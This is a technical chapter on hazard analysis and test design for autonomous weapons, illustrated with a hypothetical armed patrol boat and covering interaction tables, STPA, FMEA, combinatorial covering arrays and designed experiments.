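A weapon also faces opponents who want it to fail. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) list several causes of unpredictability, including people who systematically explore a system's weaknesses to make it misbehave. The drone experiments included a hostile pursuer, but it always flew towards the drone, and the program that settled conflicts relied on this. A real pursuer could wait, or approach from the side that would trap the drone against the boundary.

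Random tests are poor protection against such an opponent. Suppose one starting position in 1,000 leaves the drone with no safe command. A set of 500 random starts has a 61% chance of missing that position, and if one test did include it, the average score would hardly change. But an opponent who discovered the position could use it every time. A search for failures is closer to how an opponent behaves, but in the SafeDrive study the search fixed every condition before the run began, and an opponent can adapt during it.

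The sensors are different too. The researchers who tested SafeDrive varied fog because it had the greatest effect on detection of any weather condition in their simulator. Their tests did not include an aircraft whose identification equipment had lost power, or interference that looked like a missile. Gafford and colleagues' program used the pursuer's position and speed and did not have to determine whether it was hostile. These results therefore provide little evidence of how a wrong label would affect the other functions, which was central to both Patriot shootdowns.

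Rare failures are also hard to rule out because doing so takes so many runs. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without one. SafeDrive's tests took up to a few minutes each. At two minutes a run, three million would take more than 11 years on one computer, or about four days on a thousand. More computers can make that many runs practical, but the runs can reveal a failure only if the simulation includes its cause. More runs would not have revealed the F-22s' trouble at the International Date Line unless someone had simulated crossing it.

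The agent studies tested the systems least like a drone boat's steering and gun control. A conventional route planner cannot misinterpret its role in a team or yield to other agents that disagree with it. These results are more relevant to military planning systems that use language models. For other weapons, the most useful part is Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's method of measuring how much results vary when nothing important has changed.

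To apply the matched design to the patrol boat, testers could begin with six versions of the trawler encounter, one with all five functions and five that each leave out a different function, and repeat each version with small changes in timing. Switching a function off will not always work. Without collision avoidance, for example, the boat might hit the trawler when they first met, ending the run before the classifier could make its mistake. The testers would need to replace collision avoidance with a scripted turn, so that the boat still got past the trawler but no longer weaved in front of it.

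## Inventories, interaction tables and hazard analysis

Matched runs need a working boat, or at least a good simulator. Engineers can start looking for interactions much earlier, while the boat is still a set of drawings and the design is still easy to change. They can list the boat's functions, compare them in pairs and work out how the boat might cause harm. But this analysis includes only the functions, interactions and hazards that somebody thought of.

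### A database of capabilities

Conn and colleagues think autonomous weapons are too varied to regulate as one class, so they propose starting with an inventory in which governments and developers keep track of individual capabilities, such as path planning or facial recognition. A public, international database would record each capability's name and technical description, its intended uses, the types of programming behind it, and its known risks.

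Each weapon's developer would keep a fuller record, which would probably be secret. It would have 11 fields for each capability, including three on interaction.

| Field | What the developer records | What it covers about interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Name, description and variations | – |
| 2. Intended uses | Expected uses, with updates if they change | – |
| 3. Programming | AI and other computing techniques | – |
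| 4. Risks | Risks from the public database that apply here | Further risks from pairing this capability with others in the system |
| 5. Internal components | Code, sensors and algorithms | – |
| 6. External components | Networks and users' inputs | – |
| 7. Design and development | Technical, legal and ethical risks | How the capability should interact with the others |
| 8. Procurement and manufacturing | Risks at this stage | – |
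| 9. Testing | Whether the capability acts as expected | How it does interact with the others |
| 10. Training | What users and commanders must know, and how they might misuse it | – |
| 11. Deployment | Risks in the field, and legality in other countries | – |

Field 7 holds a prediction and field 9 holds a test result. A reviewer could compare them to spot interactions the designers did not expect, so the pair is the most useful part of the record.

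The worked example in the proposal is a targeting system that recognises people by face, posture or movement. Under field 4, Conn and colleagues consider pairing it with sophisticated navigation on a drone, which might help the drone find a terrorist or help a dictator terrorise citizens. The difference between those outcomes is who owns the drone. Under fields 7 and 9, they discuss training data, disguises and whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, but not how recognition interacts with any other function. They did not intend the example to be complete, but it omits the answers that would be hardest to write.

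Their question about what exactly a recognition rate of 96% means suggests what such an answer could look like. Suppose it means that the system wrongly matches 4% of the people who are not on its list. At a checkpoint that 50 people pass in a day, it would produce two false matches. On a drone that navigates itself across a town and sees 5,000 people, it would produce 200. The recognition software and its test score are the same in both places, but the navigation function has multiplied the harm that recognition errors can do.

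The proposal has no rule for rating the risk of a combination, so a developer who joins two low-risk capabilities cannot tell from the database whether the pair is also low-risk. Conn and colleagues also don't say who decides that a risk is high or how much detail an answer needs, though they call their fields a starting point. Since each record covers one capability, the patrol boat's five records would describe each of its ten pairs twice, once in each capability's record, perhaps written by different suppliers. Comparing the two descriptions would be an easy way to catch misunderstandings, but the proposal doesn't include this step.

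### An interaction table for the patrol boat

The table below has a cell for each pair of functions. The row is the function that causes an effect, and the column is the function it affects. The five diagonal cells don't count because they pair a function with itself, so 20 remain. The three completed cells come from the encounter with the trawler and together include all four ways that functions interact.

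| Cause ↓ / Affected → | Route planning | Collision avoidance | Contact classification | Engagement control | Return on lost link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | – | Conflicting commands: steers back towards a vessel that collision avoidance has just steered away from | | | |
| Collision avoidance | | – | Shared resource: takes computing capacity, so camera images go unused. Surroundings: weaving makes other vessels slow down and follow | | |
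| Contact classification | | | – | | |
| Engagement control | | | | – | |
| Return on lost link | Data: supplies the harbour as a new destination | | | | – |

A blank cell in the interaction table means that nobody has examined it. Where engineers have looked and found no interaction, they should write "none found" so that a reviewer can tell the two cases apart. They need to ask about all four ways of interacting for each cell, which makes 80 questions for five functions and 360 for ten.

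Collision avoidance affects return on lost link only through the surroundings, so the effect is easy to miss. An engineer who doesn't think of the headland will probably write "none found" in the table.

After completing a cell, analysts also have to work out how the effect could go wrong. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists questions to ask at the points where a machine and a person exchange information. For example, how much does the output change when the input changes slightly, and does performance decline gradually at the edge of the conditions the designers planned for? In the paper's invented case, an AI assistant keeps changing the landing order it recommends to an air traffic controller, who may start to ignore the recommendation or follow it without understanding it.

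The same questions apply to a pair of functions. Larwood and colleagues warn that unstable systems in sequence can amplify each other. If a function turns a 1% change in its input into a 5% change in its output, two such functions in a row turn a 1% change into one of about 25%. On the patrol boat, a small change in the trawler's track can change its label, which makes the gun turn. Requiring the label to hold for a minute before the gun moves would dampen this effect, but it would also delay the response to a real attacker by a minute.

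### Longer lists of risks

Analysts can also combine each function with each cause of failure. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, counted 31 root causes of failure in machine learning, such as mislabelled training data, and at least 15 functions in a weapon's life, from storage to detonation. This gives the US Navy's safety reviewers at least 465 combinations of one function and one cause to assess. Fifteen functions form 105 pairs, and if each function in a pair could suffer from any of the 31 causes, there would be about 100,000 combinations.

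Nagy and Miller recommend a different table for finding where a person could watch or override the machine. It lists the tasks in a mission and uses colours from green to red to rate how well the machine or a person can do each one, though they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Under the Navy's rules, a function with a person involved is rated less critical and does not need a detailed code check, which is impractical for machine learning. Involving a person may lower the criticality rating more than it lowers the risk. Patriot's crews were also supposed to stop wrong launches, but they did not always do so.

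The longest list comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 "risk elements" collected from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons. It phrases each as a question and sorts them into 13 dimensions, including legal accountability, the presence of protected people, the adequacy of testing, and the length and area of a mission. Buyers could turn the questions into contract requirements that testers can check, and commanders could use them as a checklist before a mission.

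Going through the whole list at five minutes a question would take 47 hours, so a commander would need a short selection. Stumborg and colleagues recommend that the Department of Defense maintain a standard list that users can tailor. None of the 13 dimensions is about how functions affect one another. The closest are command and control, which includes detecting unintended behaviour, and testing, which should reflect the complexity of real operations. A list drawn from existing documents will also tend to repeat the concerns already in them.

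### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, works in the other direction, from the harm to prevent back to the commands that could lead to it. A broken part is only one possible cause of a dangerous command. The patrol boat's collision avoidance and return-on-lost-link functions can illustrate the four steps that Leveson and Thomas describe.

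The analyst begins by defining losses and hazards. A loss is the loss of anything that matters to the people with a stake in the system. For the boat, the losses might be death or injury, damage to a vessel, and failure of the patrol. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Three hazards are enough here:

- H1: The boat is too close to another vessel or the shore.
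- H2: The boat's gun points at a harmless vessel.
- H3: The boat is moving among other vessels and its operator cannot control it.

The headland does not belong on this list, because the designers cannot control it. A dead radio does not belong either, because it is a possible cause of H3. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, and leaving details for later.

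In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that shows which parts command which others and what information they get back. Collision avoidance commands the rudder and receives radar and camera data. The return-on-lost-link function sets the destination and speed, and receives only the radio signal. Neither function receives anything from the other. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel like this may act on wrong assumptions about each other.

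The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst checks every command for each of them.

| How the command is unsafe | Collision avoidance: turn away | Return on lost link: head for the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Another vessel is closing head on (H1) | The radio has failed for good (H3) |
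| Given in the wrong context | The turn takes the boat out of radio contact (H3) | An avoiding turn has only briefly blocked the radio (H3) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The other vessel has already begun its own turn (H1) | The boat is halfway through an avoiding turn (H1) |
| Too long or too short | The turn continues until the boat is near the cliffs (H1) | Does not apply, because this is a single command |

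The analyst lists an unsafe command even if a safeguard should prevent harm, since the safeguard might not work in the worst case. The analyst therefore includes commands that lead to H2, even though firing requires the operator's permission.

Finally, the analyst writes causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. For example, the return-on-lost-link function might send the boat to the harbour when a turn to avoid a trawler has briefly blocked the radio. The function acts after 30 seconds without a signal, whether a headland is blocking the radio or the radio has failed. The collision-avoidance function, which made the turn, has no data on radio coverage. If the boat had kept its old destination, it would have passed the trawler, resumed its course and regained the signal. The new destination sends it into the inshore channel,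 where the radio does not reach, so the link stays lost.

This scenario suggests a requirement that the boat, before going home, return to the last place where it had a signal. That requirement needs its own analysis, because the trawler may now be there. The scenario also suggests a test that neither function's own trials would include, in which the boat turns behind a headland to avoid a vessel and the testers check whether it regains contact.

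A real analysis would be harder, because here we already knew the answer from the trawler's story. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are, and the headland is not in the diagram either. STPA makes the analyst ask when a turn would be unsafe. That question is a better prompt than an empty table cell, but someone still has to think of the headland to answer it.

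### Starting from broken parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method in which the analyst divides the system into components, lists how each one could fail, and traces the effects up to the whole system. For the patrol boat, the table would have a row for a radio that goes dead and another for a radar that misses a contact. The trawler incident would be hard to place in any row, because the return-on-lost-link function did what its designers specified.

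In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely crash and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Some STPA hazards were broader, so 13 FMEA hazards matched 11 STPA hazards.

| | Found only by STPA | Found by both | Found only by FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
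| Distinct hazards | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Of these, hazards from components interacting | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The lower row favours STPA only slightly. If two interaction hazards fell at random among the 19 hazards that only one method found, both would be ones that only STPA found about a third of the time. The methods did equally well at finding software hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for communication errors such as late signals, which commonly cause one function to disrupt another. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results and took about the same time.

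The study also used only one analyst for each method. The STPA analyst was a researcher with about five years' experience, while the FMEA analyst had 20 years in industry. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. FMEA found 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, and STPA found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If the 22 hazards STPA found are also 58% of all the hazards that exist, the total is about 38, eight more than the two analyses found together. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate how many animals they have not caught. It assumes that the two searches were independent, but a hazard that is obvious to one analyst is probably obvious to the other, so the true total is likely to be higher.

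*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA more clearly. It compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider what happens if each function fails, and finds STPA the better choice for systems made of several interacting, software-heavy parts. The two comparisons are compatible, since a car's emergency braking is a small system compared with a warship, and STPA should have a greater advantage where there are more interactions to find.

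### From missile defence to drone teams

The US Missile Defense Agency applied a method based on STPA to a much larger system, its missile defence system. This joined radars, warships and interceptors that separate programmes had developed independently, each with its own safety work. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes worksheets that required analysts to check every pair of components for commands that should pass between them but did not. For each existing command, the analysts considered the four ways it could be unsafe.

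Pereira and colleagues invented an interceptor to show the method without revealing the real system. Its launch station accepts firing instructions only after a "fire enable" command. The software sends this command when an operator enters "weapons free" and at least one radar track is active. The operators also choose the rules for retiring old tracks. If they switch off all the rules, old tracks stay active indefinitely. An accidental "weapons free" could then enable firing when there is no threat.

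In the other scenario, the launch station is connected to a simulator for tests. If a live interceptor replaces the simulator, the fire-control software registers the change only after a short delay, and a test command sent during that delay would reach a live launcher. No component fails in either scenario, and both resemble the order to ready Patriot's launchers.

The agency assessed two configurations of the real system in this way. Pereira and colleagues call the work a success but do not say how many hazards it revealed or how many the separate programmes had missed. Their account is good evidence that analysts can apply the method to a very large weapon system, but weaker evidence of how much the method adds.

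Later researchers have adapted STPA for systems in which several controllers share the work. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a 2024 doctoral thesis at MIT, searches for unsafe combinations of commands and not just single unsafe commands. The analyst looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The patrol boat has all of these:

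- Gap: no function is responsible for getting the boat back into radio contact.
- Overlap: route planning and collision avoidance both steer.
- Transfer: after 30 seconds of silence, authority over the destination passes from the operator to the boat.
- Mismatch: an operator who does not know this may think the boat is still on patrol.

Kopeikin tried the method on crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but a second analysis by any method might have found something new. Leveson, who invented STPA, also supervised the thesis.

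In Norway, researchers applied a version of STPA for coordination problems to a military programme for certifying drone operators and their aircraft. According to *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, missions with several drones had already shown poor communication, unclear roles and conflicts between what the operators and the drones were trying to do, so the analysis helped to organise these problems but did not have to predict them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies STPA to a neural-network controller with a safeguard that can override it. STPA suits this case because a neural network has few distinct parts whose failures an analyst could list.

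### Analysts, probabilities and groups of three

STPA gives analysts some guidance, but the last step, writing causal scenarios, still relies heavily on imagination. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, proposed a more formal way to write them in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), partly because new practitioners get stuck and partly because reviewers need a way to find gaps. Pereira and colleagues consider an assessment complete once the analysts have examined every command. That is a clear stopping point, but analysts can reach it without having thought of every context in which a command could be unsafe.

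None of these methods gives the probability of an outcome. Leveson and Thomas say that analysts can rank their findings by the severity of the resulting loss, which puts a possible death above a late return, but the ranking does not show which of two possible deaths is more likely. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, defends leaving probabilities out, arguing that they require random events and that neither software nor human behaviour is random. That argument is too strong if it means that testers can never estimate how often a program goes wrong, since the situations it meets can vary at random even if its code does not. However, there is little to base an estimate on before anybody has run the system.

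FMEA scores can mislead. The analyst rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, an attacker posing as a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, while a warning display that fails scored 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. The display failure therefore ranked higher, although the analyst gave the attack the maximum severity. The product is a rough guide to priorities and does not measure how varied the boat's outcomes will be.

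Interaction tables have a further weakness, because each cell holds only two functions. Part of the trawler incident needed three:

| Functions running | What happens |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance and contact classification | The camera images go unused, but the boat stays on patrol and the trawler passes it, so its track looks ordinary |
| Return on lost link and contact classification | The trawler comes up astern, but the camera still shows its nets |
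| Collision avoidance and return on lost link | The boat weaves and the trawler follows, but nothing labels the trawler |
| All three | The trawler appears to stalk the boat, the camera images go unused, and the label changes to "possible attacker" |

An engineer could check every pair in this example, confirm that each label is right, and still miss the danger. A table for groups of three would add ten entries for five functions, 120 for ten and 1,140 for twenty. STPA can in principle cover combinations of any size, because the context of an unsafe command can include any number of conditions. An analyst could write that contact classification labels a vessel a possible attacker while the boat is returning on a lost link and the camera images are unused. But the analyst would have to think of that combination first, whereas a set of tests can include every group of three without anyone suspecting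 a particular one.

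## Test design: covering combinations of functions

In combinatorial interaction testing, testers list the factors that might affect the outcome and choose a few settings for each. A program then selects tests so that every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three, occurs at least once. Testers therefore don't have to guess which of these combinations is dangerous. Engineers call the resulting set of tests a covering array, and its strength is the number of factors in each combination it covers.

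The smallest useful example has three functions that are each on or off. They form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of settings. Four tests can cover all 12 combinations. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this array for three switches, which here are three of the patrol boat's functions.

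| Test | Collision avoidance | Contact classification | Return on lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

To check the array, hide any one column. The other two columns show all four combinations.

The trawler's label changed only when all three functions were running, and none of these tests has all three on. Swapping "on" and "off" throughout gives another array of strength 2, which does include that case. Whether a tester who covers only pairs finds this fault depends on which array they happen to choose. With three on/off functions, strength 3 requires all eight possible tests.

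### Sixteen tests for the whole boat

The plan described earlier, which starts with all five functions on standby and changes one at a time, takes 16 tests. It covers only 70 of the boat's 160 pairs of settings, because it never takes two functions off standby at once. A different set of 16 tests covers all 160 pairs.

Each cell in the grid below is one test. Its row gives the mode of route planning and its column the mode of collision avoidance. Its three letters give the modes of contact classification, engagement control and return on lost link, in that order. O is off, S is standby, A is active and D is degraded.

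| | Avoidance O | Avoidance S | Avoidance A | Avoidance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning O** | OOO | SAD | ADS | DSA |
| **Planning S** | SSS | ODA | DAO | AOD |
| **Planning A** | AAA | DOS | OSD | SDO |
| **Planning D** | DDD | ASO | SOA | OAS |

Every pair of settings occurs exactly once. For example, contact classification is degraded while engagement control is active only in the cell DAO.

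Higher strengths take more tests:

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 16 |
| 3 | 640 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The numbers fit this neatly because five factors with four settings each are a convenient case. Usually some combinations have to occur more than once. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the number of tests as roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, where v is the number of settings, t the strength and n the number of factors. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, while adding settings or raising the strength requires many more. In the guide's example, 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three of ten on/off factors, which have 1,024 combinations in all.

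The boat's surroundings matter as well as its modes, so testers should add factors such as the kind of traffic, the radio coverage and the width of the channel. Three more factors with four settings each would raise the number of joint combinations from 1,024 to 65,536, but fewer than 30 tests could still cover every pair of settings.

Some combinations cannot occur or must not be allowed to. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a covering array as one that needs to cover only the valid combinations. In its example, a computer system has 36 configurations, two of them forbidden, and nine tests cover every valid pair. On the patrol boat, an interlock that keeps engagement control off whenever return on lost link is active would forbid three of the 160 pairs. Three of the 16 tests contain a forbidden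 pair, but testers could not just delete them, because each also covers nine permitted pairs that no other test covers.

Testers can also count the combinations that existing trials have covered. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests on open-source software and found that the share of combinations covered predicted how well a set detected faults. If a vessel's autonomous navigation has only run while people controlled the weapons, its trials have covered no pair of functions that includes autonomous weapon control, however many hours it has spent at sea.

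### How many conditions a fault needs

Sixty-four tests are adequate only if few faults depend on more than three factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to coincide to cause each known failure in several kinds of software. The 2010 guide extended the comparison to six kinds. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

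| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

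A single condition can be enough to cause a serious failure. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero, which crashed the ship's network and disabled the ship.

According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, all or nearly all failures involve between one and six factors, a pattern it calls the interaction rule. It adds that covering combinations of up to six factors does not guarantee finding every defect. The pattern may arise because programs seldom make decisions that depend on many variables. Of 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in the software of five airborne systems, 74% used one variable and 98% used three or fewer, though one used 19.

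The medical figures in the table come from 15 years of recalls in the United States, but only 109 of the 342 recall records for software-controlled devices had enough detail to count the conditions each failure needed. Engineers are also less likely to reproduce and explain a failure that needs seven conditions than one that needs two, so failures that need many conditions may be missing from all the records behind the table. The faults in the collision-avoidance program were inserted on purpose.

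That program is the closest of the six to a drone boat's software, and it has the lowest figure for pairs, 53%. Two other results for control software are similar. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite a study of the planner that ran NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Testing every pair of inputs found over 80% of some kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the planner's engine and interfaces. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded* (2020) describes tests of train-control software, also with inserted faults. Covering pairs caught 52% of the faults on average, groups of three 57%, and groups of four 60%.

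For a weapon, then, it is more prudent to expect pair testing to catch about half of the faults than to rely on the 97% figure for medical devices. The train results also suggest that raising the strength beyond pairs may help very little. The paper suggests that tests that included timing might catch more, so the missed faults may depend more on when things happen than on how many settings coincide.

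### Does the pattern hold for software that learns?

None of the six kinds of software in the table learned its behaviour from data. The likely explanation for the interaction rule does not apply to neural networks, because they don't decide by working through written "if" conditions. Some newer evidence exists, most of it about image and text models.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested five such models, including one that reads traffic signs. They disturbed the inputs in three ways, such as darkening or blurring an image, at five levels of severity each. This gave 216 combinations, including those with one or more disturbances absent. If the disturbances acted independently, a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate disturbances would be right about 50% of the time under all three, which is the product of those rates. Real disturbances often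 interact, so the researchers trained a second model on the tests with at most two disturbances and used it to predict the results of the tests with all three.

The predictions for combinations of three and four disturbances had an aggregate error below 7%, though the error reached about 11 percentage points where three disturbances were all fairly strong. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test pairs and infer the rest, but only for questions about average accuracy. Even when the predicted average is almost exactly right, the model may always mislabel one particular view of a trawler. The disturbances also all affected the input of a single model, whereas the boat's functions affect one another.

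*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a later study, is less comforting. It ran all 1,296 combinations of four disturbances on image, text and programming tasks to find those that damaged performance most while leaving the input realistic. These had one to four disturbances. Four was the most the researchers could combine, so the study cannot show at what number adding another disturbance stops being useful.

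NIST cites experiments by Klück and colleagues (2023) on complete automated driving systems, in which tests of strength 3 found every type of fault the researchers were looking for, while random tests and guided searches did not always do so. For applications built on language models, however, *STELLAR* (2026) reports that a guided search consistently found more failing inputs than combinatorial tests. These results are compatible, because a search can find many failures of the same type. For a boat with learned components, strength 3 seems a sensible starting point, but there is no good evidence yet that testers could safely stop there.

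### Measuring an interaction

A covering array makes sure that a combination occurs in some test, but it does not measure how much the combination changed the result. Engineers measure that with designed experiments, choosing the runs so that comparing averages gives the effect of each factor and the size of their interactions.

The earlier example of the weaving boat shows the difference. The boat changed course 40 times an hour when return on lost link and collision avoidance were both running, but no more than five times an hour otherwise. Suppose contact classification has no effect on steering. The four tests in the small array at the start would then record 1, 3, 40 and 5 course changes an hour.

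These four tests work well for finding trouble, because 40 course changes an hour is hard to overlook, but they are misleading about the effect of contact classification. Course changes average 4 an hour in the two tests with classification on and 20.5 in the two with it off, so classification seems to prevent 16.5 course changes an hour, although it has no effect on them. The four tests cannot separate its effect from the interaction between the other two functions, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Running all eight combinations would solve this, since the average would be 12.25 whether classification was on or off.

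With five on/off functions, six tests can cover every combination of settings for any two functions. Estimating the effect of each function and the interactions between all ten pairs takes 16 runs, provided that interactions among three or more functions are negligible. Separating every possible interaction takes all 32 combinations. Each run contributes to every estimate, so a 16-run experiment compares eight runs with a given function on to eight with it off, and does this for all five functions. This uses sea time much more efficiently than running a separate trial for each question.

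Testers can use a covering array to find failures among many factors, then run a designed experiment on the few that seem to be involved. Narrowing them down is a separate problem, because one failed test of the patrol boat contains ten pairs and ten triples of settings, any of which might have caused the failure. *BayesFLo* (2024) does this by assigning probabilities to the possible causes. Its example is an automatic emergency braking system with 15 factors and six failed runs. One version of the analysis treated the settings of the five newest factors as twice as likely to be at fault as the others, because they had been tested less.

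### A search vessel in Norway

*Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, 2025) applied designed experiments to an uncrewed vessel from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The vessel had to find a ship in distress, starting from the position given in the ship's distress call. All runs took place in the company's simulator, which engineers had calibrated against real trials. A run succeeded if the vessel detected the ship.

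Company specialists chose 12 factors. Six described the sea and the ship in distress: wind speed, wave height, visibility, and the ship's speed, heading and distance from its reported position. The others were the size of the ship and five settings of the search vessel, including its search range and the angle and resolution of its camera. The team gave each factor a low and a high setting and tried 16 of the 4,096 possible combinations. Six of the factors affected the result, and the others showed no effect. The ship's distance from its reported position had the clearest effect. The vessel found the ship in 75% of runs when the reported position was correct, and in none when it was wrong by 5 kilometres.

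The team then varied the six sea and ship factors more finely, once for each camera resolution, and looked closely at the areas where the specialists were unsure what would happen.

| Stage | Settings per factor | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second screening, low-resolution camera | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Second screening, high-resolution camera | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| Closer look, low-resolution camera | 2 | 8 | 1 |
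| Closer look, high-resolution camera | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Same area, every combination, high-resolution camera | 2 | 64 | 40 |

The high-resolution camera did worse. In some conditions, it was reliable only when the ship was within 2 kilometres of its reported position, while the low-resolution camera worked almost everywhere out to 4 kilometres. A supplier who tested the cameras alone would probably have recommended the sharper one. The study does not explain the weakness, because Haugen and colleagues were not looking for root causes. They suggest either changing the design or switching to low resolution in difficult conditions. The switch would be another function with its own modes, and it would need testing alongside the rest.

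The study took 259 runs, while testing every combination at each stage would have taken 52,315. According to the team, the usual approach of starting from favourable conditions and changing one factor at a time would have found none of the failures.

The team chose their runs expecting interactions among three or more factors to be insignificant. When they ran all 64 combinations in one area, they found that such interactions did matter. The eight-run experiment had still given a fair idea of how bad the area was (75% of its runs failed, against 62.5% of the full 64), but it could not have shown why so many runs failed.

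The single failure in the closer look at the low-resolution camera is even more worrying. The team moved outwards from it in all six factors at once. Every run failed when each factor moved by 0.08% of its range, and every run succeeded at 0.16%. They put the chance of failure in the surrounding area at 0.8% to 1.6%, but that figure compares the width of the pocket of failures with the width of the area. If the pocket is equally narrow in all six directions, it fills less than a billionth of the area's volume, and eight runs would almost certainly miss it. Either there are a great many such pockets, or this one stretches a long way in directions the team did not try, and both possibilities would make the failure more important than it looks.

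Haugen and colleagues studied one system from one company, and they recommend the method when resources are limited and the system is not safety-critical, but an armed boat is safety-critical. The study's factors were also mostly conditions and settings, so it shows more about how to find a vessel's weak spots than about how one autonomous function disturbs another. For an armed boat, the method would help testers decide early where to look, before more thorough tests.

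### Testing at several levels of assembly

In a group of drone boats, each boat has functions, and each function has components. A single array covering all of them would be enormous. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing each level in turn, using the example of a network of satellites that search a wide area and report to a central controller.

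Engineers start with the smallest parts they can test, using methods suited to each, such as code coverage for ordinary software and added noise for a neural network. They then combine sensors, control software and learning algorithms into a satellite and use a covering array to look for interactions among them. For instance, a sensor might produce values outside the range that purchased control software expects. Once a satellite passes, engineers treat it as a single component in tests of the network. Factors in those tests include the number and position of the satellites, storms and simulated attacks. If the network fails, engineers work back down through the levels to find the part responsible.

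This approach can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose each of the patrol boat's five functions has six internal on/off settings. Together they have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Testing each function exhaustively by itself takes 64 tests, or 320 for all five. Another 64 tests on the assembled boat cover every group of three modes, for a total of 384.

The calculation assumes that a function's mode fully determines how it affects the others, which is often untrue. Two functions may both be "active" while one uses a setting that takes twice the processor time, and this difference won't show in a test that records only the mode. Before moving up a level, engineers should identify which internal settings change what a function sends out, commands or consumes, and keep those as factors.

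Lanus and colleagues also extend testing beyond launch, because satellites may learn, wear out or receive new software. Engineers would repeat the relevant tests after each change and use what they learn in the next design. The satellite network is a generic illustration of the framework, so it does not show how many faults the framework would find or what it would cost.

### Levels, order and chance

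All these methods start from a list of factors, and they can miss any failure that depends on a factor nobody listed. The list may also change. Richard and colleagues point out that AI agents can select new tools and sources while they run, and that an agent with a memory is no longer quite the same system that testers examined a week earlier.

Continuous quantities cause a different problem. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) states that a covering array requires a few fixed settings for each factor, so testers usually divide each continuous range into classes within which they expect the same behaviour. For the patrol boat's radio, they might try gaps of 10 seconds and 60 seconds, one on each side of the 30-second rule. This works when testers know where behaviour changes, which was not the case for the pocket in the Norwegian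 study. Finer divisions also require many more tests. Covering every group of three factors takes at least 64 tests with four settings per factor, and at least 512 with eight.

An ordinary covering array also does not account for the order of events. The patrol boat met the trawler, turned, and then lost its link. If the link had failed first, the boat would already have been heading home when the trawler appeared, and the two might never have shared a channel. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that combinatorial testing may be less effective for real-time software that depends on sequences of events.

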